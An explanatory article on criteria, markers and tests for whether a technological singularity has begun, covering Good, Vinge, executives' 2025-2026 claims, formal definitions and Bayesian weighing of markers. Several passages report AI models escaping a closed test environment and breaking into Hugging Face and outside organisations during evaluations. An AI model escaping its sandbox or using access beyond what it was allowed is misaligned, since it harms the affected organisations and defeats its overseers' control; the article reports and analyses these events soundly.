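# How to Tell Whether a Technological Singularity Has Begun: Criteria, Proposed Markers and Tests

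## What people mean by a technological singularity, and who says it has begun

A technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. In most versions of the idea, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that designs machines better than they do, it designs a better one, and people can no longer keep up. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable answer, as 1/x does when x is zero. Writers spent decades describing the technological singularity as a future event, but in 2025 and 2026 some of the people who run the largest AI companies started saying it had begun.

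### Where the idea comes from

Three texts carry most of the history, and the latest of them, Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), quotes the other two.

The oldest description of a technological singularity is second-hand. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating changes in technology and human life. These changes seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people knew. Ulam attributed this to technology in general, and did not mention thinking machines or propose a mechanism.

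I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument depends on the unstated assumption that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If each generation of machines is twice as hard to design as the last, a designer twice as able only keeps pace. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

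Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. He described four ways it could happen: computers become superhumanly intelligent, large networks do so together with their users, people and computers become closely linked, or biology improves the human brain. He also described a limit on foresight, which Good's passage does not. He called the singularity a point "where our old models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future when they tried to extrapolate. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put the date at 2045.

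### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about the singularity involve three different growth curves, though people often call any fast growth exponential. Suppose a quantity is 1 today and will be 2 in eight years.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases at a constant percentage rate, so it always takes the same time to double. If it starts at 1 and doubles every eight years, it goes on to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The numbers become enormous, but no date on the curve marks a change in the pattern of growth.

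In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 might reach 2 in year 8, 4 in year 12, 8 in year 14 and 16 in year 15, and the formula would give infinity in year 16. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, and it can't be used to predict what happens after it fails.

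Logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, starts like exponential growth and then levels off. With a ceiling of 100 and readings again taken every eight years, the rounded series is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. The first four readings are almost impossible to distinguish from those of the exponential series.

Of the three curves, only the hyperbolic one has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Writers on the subject are careless about this distinction. Vinge, for example, wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he described each generation of minds producing the next on a shorter time scale, which is closer to hyperbolic growth.

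### Criteria and markers

A criterion is a stated condition that, if met, counts as a singularity under a given definition. A marker is a measurable quantity that is supposed to indicate that a singularity has begun or is near, without being the singularity itself. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine yields a criterion, which is that a machine exists that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Once such a machine exists, the only remaining question is whether the explosion follows.

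Vinge defined the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence and distinguished it from the "symptoms" he expected beforehand: machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs, serious technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever more quickly. Each of these symptoms can have other causes. A recession can put people out of work, and a new medium can spread ideas faster. Vinge also said that if no singularity were coming, he would expect hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design work. Few of those who now say the singularity has begun have described what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

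### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made an early claim that the singularity had begun. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Altman wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) had begun to do real cognitive work, and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive. He gave most weight to the use of AI in AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

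Altman's essay is an odd announcement of a singularity, because he describes progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve", which has no singular point. He also forecasts developments more or less year by year, with novel insights from AI in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, whereas Vinge's singularity is an opaque wall that would make such forecasts impossible.

According to Fair Observer, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted on the social network X in January 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity. In another post that month, he named 2026 as its year. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור*, an Israeli news report, Musk was responding to a personal account from David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that AI coding tools let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous ten years.

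Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, used a more cautious phrase in May 2026, when he closed Google's annual developer conference by placing humanity at "the foothills of the singularity". Later press coverage changed this to its "early stages". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he justified the phrase by saying that agents were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was accelerating some areas of science and mathematics. He repeated the phrase in a July essay. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the essay estimated the impact at ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, which would be a very large but finite change. Hassabis still places artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with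 human-level ability across all intellectual tasks, two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously.

Altman returned to the subject in July 2026, saying on the podcast Relentless, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The published quotations are enthusiastic but contain very little evidence. He pointed to an exponential curve of progress and said that no single moment on it stood out as the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Reporters had to define the singularity themselves, and their definitions differed. ABC News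 described it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described it as the point at which AI-driven progress accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it, and warned readers not to take Altman's remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built AGI or an endlessly self-improving system. A machine that improved itself slowly could meet the first definition but not the second.

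Musk gave more concrete evidence that summer. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes a post in which he cited AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. AI systems had done both. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, a rival developer, then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into several outside organisations during a security evaluation.

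Live Science asked sceptics about the summer's claims. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the break-ins on badly isolated test environments rather than a tipping point, and said people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, called the claim "laughable". He said "singularity" usually means a step beyond AGI, and that AGI itself would require a machine to match the best human experts on a list of ten tasks he had helped to draw up. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight, because every point on an exponential curve looks critical when you are at it. He added that being very good at many things is still not enough.

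The next piece of evidence could not be explained by a misconfigured test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that the work took about six weeks and that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later, the community that maintains Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the original statement and relies on no hidden assumptions, though no human yet knows why the theorem is true.

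On 22 November, Musk replied to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked about the Riemann hypothesis: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), a Dutch blog post, embeds his reply. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no evidence. He was clearly referring to the proof, since he had called it a feat of superintelligence the day before. But a superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task, and even a great proof shows ability at only one.

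Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised roughly that objection. In a reply that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints in full, he observed that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. One can doubt whether driving is an intellectual task, but the objection shows how much depends on the word "every".

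The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better marker than anything else in this list, partly because people had picked it out beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who called it the challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign and said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035. He still treated the proof as a warning, comparing it to uranium enriched well short of weapons grade, which is worrying because of what the same process might produce next. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more excited but also described something still to come. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he wrote that models "are clearly going to be" intelligent enough to automate all of AI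 research, so on his account Good's intelligence explosion has yet to start.

### Which singularity?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained in July that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making the claim had defined the term. Hassabis is a partial exception. He told Semafor that by "singularity" he means "the era that we're in", but this definition does not help much, because a claim that we are in the singularity, or at its foothills, can hardly be wrong if the word means the present.

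The older meanings are more demanding, and the same evidence counts differently under each. Von Neumann's version depends on whether human affairs still go on in a recognisable form, and a proof about prime numbers has almost no bearing on that. The proof does count towards Good's version, since proving theorems is an intellectual activity, but his machine must surpass everybody at all such activities, including designing machines. Vinge's version adds that people's old ways of forecasting must have failed, and a missed forecast for one theorem is only slight evidence of that. Marcus also cites a description by Kurzweil in which people merge with AI through links between brain and computer, and the Riemann proof is irrelevant to that. Anyone judging whether the singularity has begun must therefore specify which meaning they are using before weighing the evidence.

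## Choosing a definition that can be tested

Most definitions of the singularity are too loose to test. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation. The printing press would meet that definition, and perhaps the smartphone would too. Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, later tried to be more exact. After almost a decade of collecting arguments on both sides, he concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three parts: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

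Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. Eden's examples include intelligence, economic output and the amount of computing a dollar buys. Discontinuity is a turning point beyond which people cannot foresee events. Eden uses superintelligence to mean minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores become meaningless.

A criterion that requires acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity is not met if any one of them is missing. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but rejects discontinuity. He argues that the arrival of machine minds would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier jumps in complexity did. On his view, there would be no singularity even if a machine could outthink every human.

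Discontinuity is also the hardest part to define. Eden allows it to last from a few hours to several decades, and a discontinuity of several decades looks a lot like gradual change. A forum post, *What are the differences between a singularity*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still expects a slow takeoff. Christiano's own criterion, which compares successive doublings of world output, is one way to quantify the difference.

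### Three schools that contradict one another

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future very strange, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Good's intelligence-explosion school holds that smarter minds can build still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear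 chain reaction.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that superhuman designers won't speed up the trend, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

The definition of "singularity" affects how a test result should be interpreted. If a forecaster correctly dates an AI milestone ten years ahead, that is evidence for smooth acceleration and against an event horizon, while a badly wrong forecast is evidence for the reverse. Someone who says "singularity" without specifying which school's definition they mean can count either result as a success. Altman's 2025 essay used both an event horizon and a smooth curve in the same argument.

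Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in use, though he thought most of them belonged to roughly the same three groups. Some of the others are very different from anything Musk or Altman could mean. One defines the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-curve, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and put its centre at 1925, which would be the date of the singularity in physics under this definition. Another meaning requires no acceleration, only that machine ability rises at a constant pace until it passes a fixed level of human ability.

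Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also warned that historical data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence-explosion and event-horizon versions. Past growth is informative only if the singularity comes from a process that was already running. Even for the accelerating-change version, researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same data. Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted them and concluded that the pace of change was doubling every decade.

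For some versions it may be better to look for the mechanism. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggests that finding feedback loops with increasing returns, in which doubling the input more than doubles the output, may reveal accelerating change as it emerges. With AI there are several loops to check. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that also improves chip technology, and AI that also improves chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to close first, because training a model takes less time than building a factory, so an observer who watches only the factories could miss an explosion in software.

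### Attempts at a formal criterion

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence going to infinity in finite time.

In the strong version, a quantity goes to infinity. It would pass any threshold on the way, so a strong singularity would also be a singularity of every other kind. But physics limits all computers, and Kendiukhov concedes that no machine can reach infinity. He uses infinity to model a change of regime. Because no real system could meet the strong criterion, it would never give a false alarm or detect a singularity. Kendiukhov suggests looking for growth that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

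A weak singularity can happen, but detecting it requires measuring people and machines on the same scale. Kendiukhov uses arithmetic operations per second, which he admits is crude. Estimates for the human brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of 10¹⁹, and he gives about 10¹⁷ for Summit, a leading supercomputer of the time. He also assumes that processors double in speed every 18 months. On that trend, machines passed the lowest estimate about 18 years before they reached Summit's speed and will reach the highest about 40 years after. The date of the weak singularity is therefore uncertain by nearly six decades, even if speed is a good measure of intelligence.

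Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) claim in *The Advent of Technological Singularity* to have the first objective metric for the singularity. They set three conditions, which are that someone must achieve AGI, it must replicate, and it must become visible. The visibility condition is a good idea because nobody can test a machine that nobody knows about. However, they regard replication and visibility as practically assured, since machines can already copy machines and secrets get out, so their test depends on whether someone has achieved AGI.

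To estimate its chances, they listed nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven milestones, from a theorem-proving program in 1996 to a poker program in 2017. They assigned subjective probabilities to what each milestone showed about each ability, then combined them using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The average of the nine results was 83%.

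Bayes' theorem is sound, but the numbers used in it here are opinions. An ability that machines have not shown at all keeps a probability of 50%, so a world with no AI would, oddly, score 50%. Averaging is also doubtful. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probability of having them all is the product of the nine final figures, about 14%. Even a correct 83% would only be the probability that AGI arrives at some unstated time, which has no bearing on whether a singularity has begun.

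Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2016), grants that the process might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he keeps the name because pushing intelligence far beyond human capacity in a short time would be similar enough. That seems reasonable, since a test can work even if the name is slightly wrong.

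Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, and this is harder to dismiss than his other quibble. A score that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 grows exponentially while its logarithm rises in equal steps, yet both describe the same machine. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows that a change of scale alone can produce a singularity. A chess program that improves steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1, might score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which looks unremarkable. Converted into 1/(1 − score), these become 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and the next score, 1, becomes infinity. People make the same conversion whenever they switch from reporting a system's success rate to reporting how many attempts it makes per error.

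Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially on a reasonable scale. The growth condition is essential because self-improvement can level off. If the first redesign adds half of a machine's original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the machine can keep improving forever without reaching twice its original ability. Under ABC News's definition, the threshold at which technology can improve itself, that machine would qualify as a singularity.

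### Who is watching

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, also asked who would notice an explosion. He imagined a society of software minds (insiders) running on ever faster computers while ordinary people (outsiders) watch.

If everything in the simulation speeds up together, the insiders notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. The outsiders do notice a speed-up at first. They can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind and eventually may see only noise. One reason is that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, although outsiders could still monitor crude statistical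 and thermodynamic properties. They would certainly notice an explosion that spread outwards by turning more and more matter into computers, because they would be competing with it for resources.

Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, but the problem exists in a milder form today. A laboratory that runs ten times as many AI agents might get ten times as much research done in a month, even though each agent gets no more done per hour than before. A test must therefore specify which measure of time it uses. Tests of claims about human affairs should use calendar time, and the safest things to measure are those that people can measure without understanding what the machines are doing, such as electricity use or economic output.

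### Scoring unpredictability

Vinge's version, in which old models fail and people can no longer see ahead, is the one people most often declare fulfilled after a shock. A post on the Substack blog blakeelias objects that people discard models all the time, whether because a prediction went badly wrong, a better model came along, or someone found a simpler explanation. Having to discard a model is a much weaker condition than a singularity. The post also questions whether technology was ever under human control, which is a problem for definitions that depend on losing control.

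Forecasting records can be used to measure whether a singularity is approaching as an event horizon, a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Forecasters assign probabilities to dated questions, and their accuracy can later be measured with a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters' scores can then be compared with the score of a naive rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. If informed forecasters beat the rule, they can still predict something about the future. If an event horizon is near, their advantage should shrink towards zero on many kinds of question, and at shorter and shorter range.

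One possible test is to track how far ahead forecasters can still beat the naive rule and whether that distance is shrinking. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially, which sets a prediction horizon. As an illustration, a 1% error that doubles every year reaches 64% in six years, while one that doubles every month gets there in six months. But Hamacher's model covers supply, demand and prices and includes no superhuman minds, so a short horizon can also result from ordinary market chaos.

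Scoring machines on the same questions as people would help to separate the two cases. Both should fail if the world has become chaotic, but good machines might still predict it if it has only become too complicated for people. Metaculus, a website that pools probability forecasts, has run such comparisons. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, an early one, reported that AI forecasters did not yet match experienced human forecasters.

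Surprise alone is poor evidence that a singularity has begun. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events should expect about ten of them to happen, and if none does, the probabilities were probably too high. The Riemann hypothesis was proved much earlier than the 2035 date some people had expected, but that was an error on only one question. Forecasters who consistently expect AI advances too late can move their dates earlier, which makes their forecasts useful again.

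What people failed to predict also matters. The strong event-horizon claim relies on the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who couldn't predict any of its moves could still have bet sensibly on who would win. Hutter likewise expects some general aspects of a singularity to be predictable even if its details are incomprehensible.

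### One world, several verdicts

Few of these definitions come with a threshold. The economist William Nordhaus gave one, 20% annual growth, but most of the others below are examples of thresholds someone could set. The threshold for computing power is stricter than exponential growth because gradual change can be exponential.

| Definition | Observable | Threshold | Data source | What would count against it |
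|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change in technology | Time taken for computing power per dollar to double | Three doublings in a row, each quicker than the last | Hardware prices and speeds | Doubling times that hold steady or lengthen |
| Accelerating change in the economy | Growth of world output | 20% a year | National accounts | Growth in its usual range |
| Event horizon | Forecasters' advantage over a naive rule, one year ahead | No advantage for two years running, across many subjects | Archived forecasts | Forecasters who still beat the rule |
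| Intelligence explosion | Further improvements that each AI improvement sets off | On average, more than one of similar size | Developers' research records, open to outside checks | Gains that shrink with each generation |
| Weak singularity (Kendiukhov) | Machine and human scores on the same tasks | Machine beats the best person on every task in a fixed list | Independent testing | One listed task at which people still win |
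| Strong singularity (Kendiukhov) | Machine intelligence on a fixed scale | Infinity | None possible | Any finite reading |
| Visible, replicated AGI (Lara and colleagues) | A general system, copies of it, public knowledge of it | All three | Public demonstrations | A system that fails outside its speciality |
| Three-part singularity (Eden) | Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | A separate threshold for each | The sources for each part | Any one part missing |

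In a hypothetical year, AI writes most new software, world output grows by 3%, and AI systems keep beating benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) soon after researchers publish them.

The economic definition is clearly not met, and the strong singularity could not be met in any world. The weak singularity has arrived if the fixed list of tasks consists of those benchmarks, but it may not have if the list includes LeCun's example of learning to drive with 20 hours of practice. Copying and publicity are no obstacle to meeting Lara and colleagues' conditions, so the argument would be over whether beating benchmarks makes a system general. Every part of Eden's combination is unproven, and growth of 3% makes the discontinuity especially doubtful.

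The three facts are not enough to tell whether the singularity has begun under the remaining definitions. They don't include how long computing power takes to double. The falling benchmarks support an event horizon if they repeatedly surprised forecasters, and count against one if they fell roughly when forecasters expected. AI-written software shows that a self-improvement loop may exist, because AI research is partly software work, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is. A laboratory could double its output of code and make only a tenth more progress. Two people could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

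### Fixing the test in advance

People making a claim should write down five things before the results are known: the unit, the threshold, the data source, the deadline and the judge. Otherwise, they can easily choose a definition afterwards that fits the results. The history of one Metaculus question shows how much can go wrong even when people try to set the terms in advance.

The early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, required a single unified system to pass four tests. The system had to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation, and score 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences. It also had to reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Finally, it had to explore all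 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The units and thresholds are mostly clear, but the name for what they define has changed. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a repost that circulated in March 2023, has the same four tests but replaces "artificial general intelligence" with "weakly general AI". The earlier forecasts, if quoted as dates for AGI, were therefore dates for something less than AGI.

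A companion question sets a harder standard. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested* preserves its wording as of February 2026. The standard includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to unmask the machine, the assembly of a detailed model car, and an average of 90% on a wide-ranging set of questions. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* listed forecasts of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for the harder standard, nearly five years later. It also listed a forecast of about 42 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence.

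A definition with an exact threshold can still be hard to test if outsiders can't get the data. For example, only a developer knows how many SAT papers are in its training data, so an outsider can't independently check a limit on that number.

The deadline is weaker still. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of 1 January 2200. Such a distant date is harmless in a question about when something will happen, but a claim that the singularity has already begun needs a date by which its supporters would admit they were wrong.

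A testable definition must also specify who decides whether it has been met. The original question accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers", and leaves disputes to its author and two AI experts he chooses. For the harder question, the betting site Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* accepts a demonstration, a developers' statement or a committee vote, whichever comes first, so a company could settle the question before anyone had seen its system work. That is a bad rule, because AI developers have been among those announcing the singularity. Another market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, relied on agreement among unnamed "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased.

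A test of the event-horizon version could have a forecasting site draw 200 questions at random at the start of 2027 and again at the start of 2028. The questions would come from a large pool covering science, politics, business and technology, all with answers due within the year. The draw is random because people who choose questions by hand tend to pick whatever has just surprised them. The unit is the Brier score, and the threshold is that forecasters do no better than a published naive rule in each year. If they beat the rule in either year, the claim has failed. The source is the site's public archive, the deadline is 31 January 2029, and the judges are three named statisticians with no money in AI companies.

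## Deciding whether a proposed marker is worth anything

Meeting a criterion settles whether the singularity has begun, whereas a marker is only a clue. People tend to notice a marker when its value has just changed sharply, which is a bad time to decide what it means. It is safer to ask six questions about a marker before looking at its latest value. Suppose, for example, someone says the singularity will have begun once AI writes 90% of all new computer code.

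1. Which part of the definition does it track? AI-written code bears on the intelligence explosion, because better software can produce better AI. It has almost no bearing on whether people can still forecast next year's events, so it is a poor marker of an event horizon.

2. By what mechanism? Faster coding should speed up AI research, and faster research should produce AI that codes better still. The chain breaks if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments.

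3. Would it also move under gradual change? Something like it has moved before. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for a processor, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and no singularity followed.

4. Does it lead or lag? If AI laboratories reach 90% years before everyone else, a worldwide figure will reach it too late to warn anybody.

5. Why this threshold? Suppose AI's share of the coding takes no time at all. People still have to write the remaining tenth, so the whole job goes ten times faster. At 80% it would go five times faster, and at 95% twenty times. Nothing special happens at 90%, which is just a round number.

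6. Can anyone game it or redefine it? An AI system can write ten lines where a person would write two, which raises its share without getting more done. Some of the companies that report such shares also sell the tools.

The same questions apply to the machine-to-machine share (the fraction of all communication that runs between machines) and to thresholds on AI benchmarks.

### How far one marker should move an opinion

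Even a marker that does well on all six questions can be weak evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability, their prior, that a singularity is under way. The marker fires, meaning it reaches its threshold, in 90% of cases in which a singularity is under way. It also gives false alarms, firing in 10% of cases in which none is.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 worlds that look like ours, a singularity is under way in 100. The marker fires in 90 of those 100, and also in 990 of the 9,900 worlds without a singularity. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are true, so the probability of a singularity after an alarm is about 8%. Most alarms are false because worlds without a singularity far outnumber worlds with one.

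Bayes' rule gives the same answer with less counting. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm if a singularity is under way divided by its probability if one is not, here 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of one in twelve.

Two people can agree on everything about a marker and still draw different conclusions from it, because they started with different estimates of the probability that a singularity has begun. If the marker fires, someone who started at 20% should go to 69%. If it doesn't fire, someone who started at 1% should drop to about 0.1%.

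A higher threshold often helps. Suppose a stricter version of the marker catches only 60% of true cases but gives false alarms in 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio rises to 60, and an alarm now raises someone's probability that a singularity has begun from 1% to about 38%. However, the stricter marker misses four singularities in ten.

We can estimate a marker's false-alarm rate roughly from history, by checking how often it would have fired in past decades when no singularity was under way. We have no such record for the hit rate, so a figure like 90% is always a judgement about the mechanism linking the marker to a singularity. Yudkowsky makes this point about a computer's victory at the board game Go in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He writes that if we had watched a thousand Earths, we might know whether such a win reliably comes ten years before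 AGI, but we have watched only one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who argue that the singularity has begun usually list several markers, and a long list looks like stronger evidence than it is. If markers with a likelihood ratio of 9 each are independent, so that one false alarm makes another no more likely, two alarms raise a 1% prior to 45% and three raise it to 88%.

But suppose the markers are spending on data centres, the number of AI agents in use and the amount of AI-written code. An investment boom would raise all three without any singularity, so if the first gives a false alarm, the second probably will too. If the second fires in 95% of the cases where the first gave a true alarm and in 80% of those where it gave a false one, it multiplies the odds of a singularity by only about 1.2. Two alarms then raise the 1% prior to just under 10%, barely more than one alarm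 did.

Two markers count mostly the same evidence twice if the second would be unsurprising once the first had appeared, even with no singularity under way. In that case, the second adds little evidence. News reports make double counting worse, because a dozen articles can describe the same break-in.

### Vinge's symptoms, thirty-three years on

Most of the symptoms Vinge published in 1993 make poor markers, even though he could not have chosen them to fit the news of 2026.

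Vinge expected other creative people to run into the opaque wall that science-fiction writers had already met. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when everyday technology could produce anything visible. Because this symptom had already appeared when he wrote, at least 33 years before any singularity, it can't be used to date the start of one.

Machines have also moved into higher-level jobs. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that AI is upending how programmers work. Vinge's stronger version, in which an ever smaller elite does the truly productive work, is harder to assess. He thought that this too had begun, with the mathematics and design software of his day, and gradual change would also move machines slowly into higher-level jobs.

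The "true technological unemployment" he predicted has not clearly appeared. The Straits Times says it remains to be seen how much AI will disrupt labour markets. This is probably the most useful symptom on the list, because governments publish the figures and one impressive demonstration can't easily satisfy it.

The last proposed symptom before the event was the ever faster spread of radical ideas. The idea that AI might evade human control has certainly spread, but not at record speed. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes this risk as "once the stuff of science fiction", and reports that about eight in ten American adults now call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But one of the people interviewed, a Minnesota truck driver, explained his worry by citing *Terminator*, a film released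 four decades earlier, in 1984.

Vinge thought the singularity's arrival would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and that with enough networked devices it might seem as if our machines as a whole had suddenly woken up. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and neither company knew at first. But Vinge expected the "Posthuman era" to follow within a month or two at most, and three months later people were still running both companies.

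Vinge proposed that if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that no singularity was coming. Whether it did depends on how performance is measured. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing around then, but chips kept getting faster in other ways, mainly by doing more calculations at once.

### Canaries

Vinge relied on his own judgement, but Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, developed a method for collecting markers from many experts. They called these markers canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

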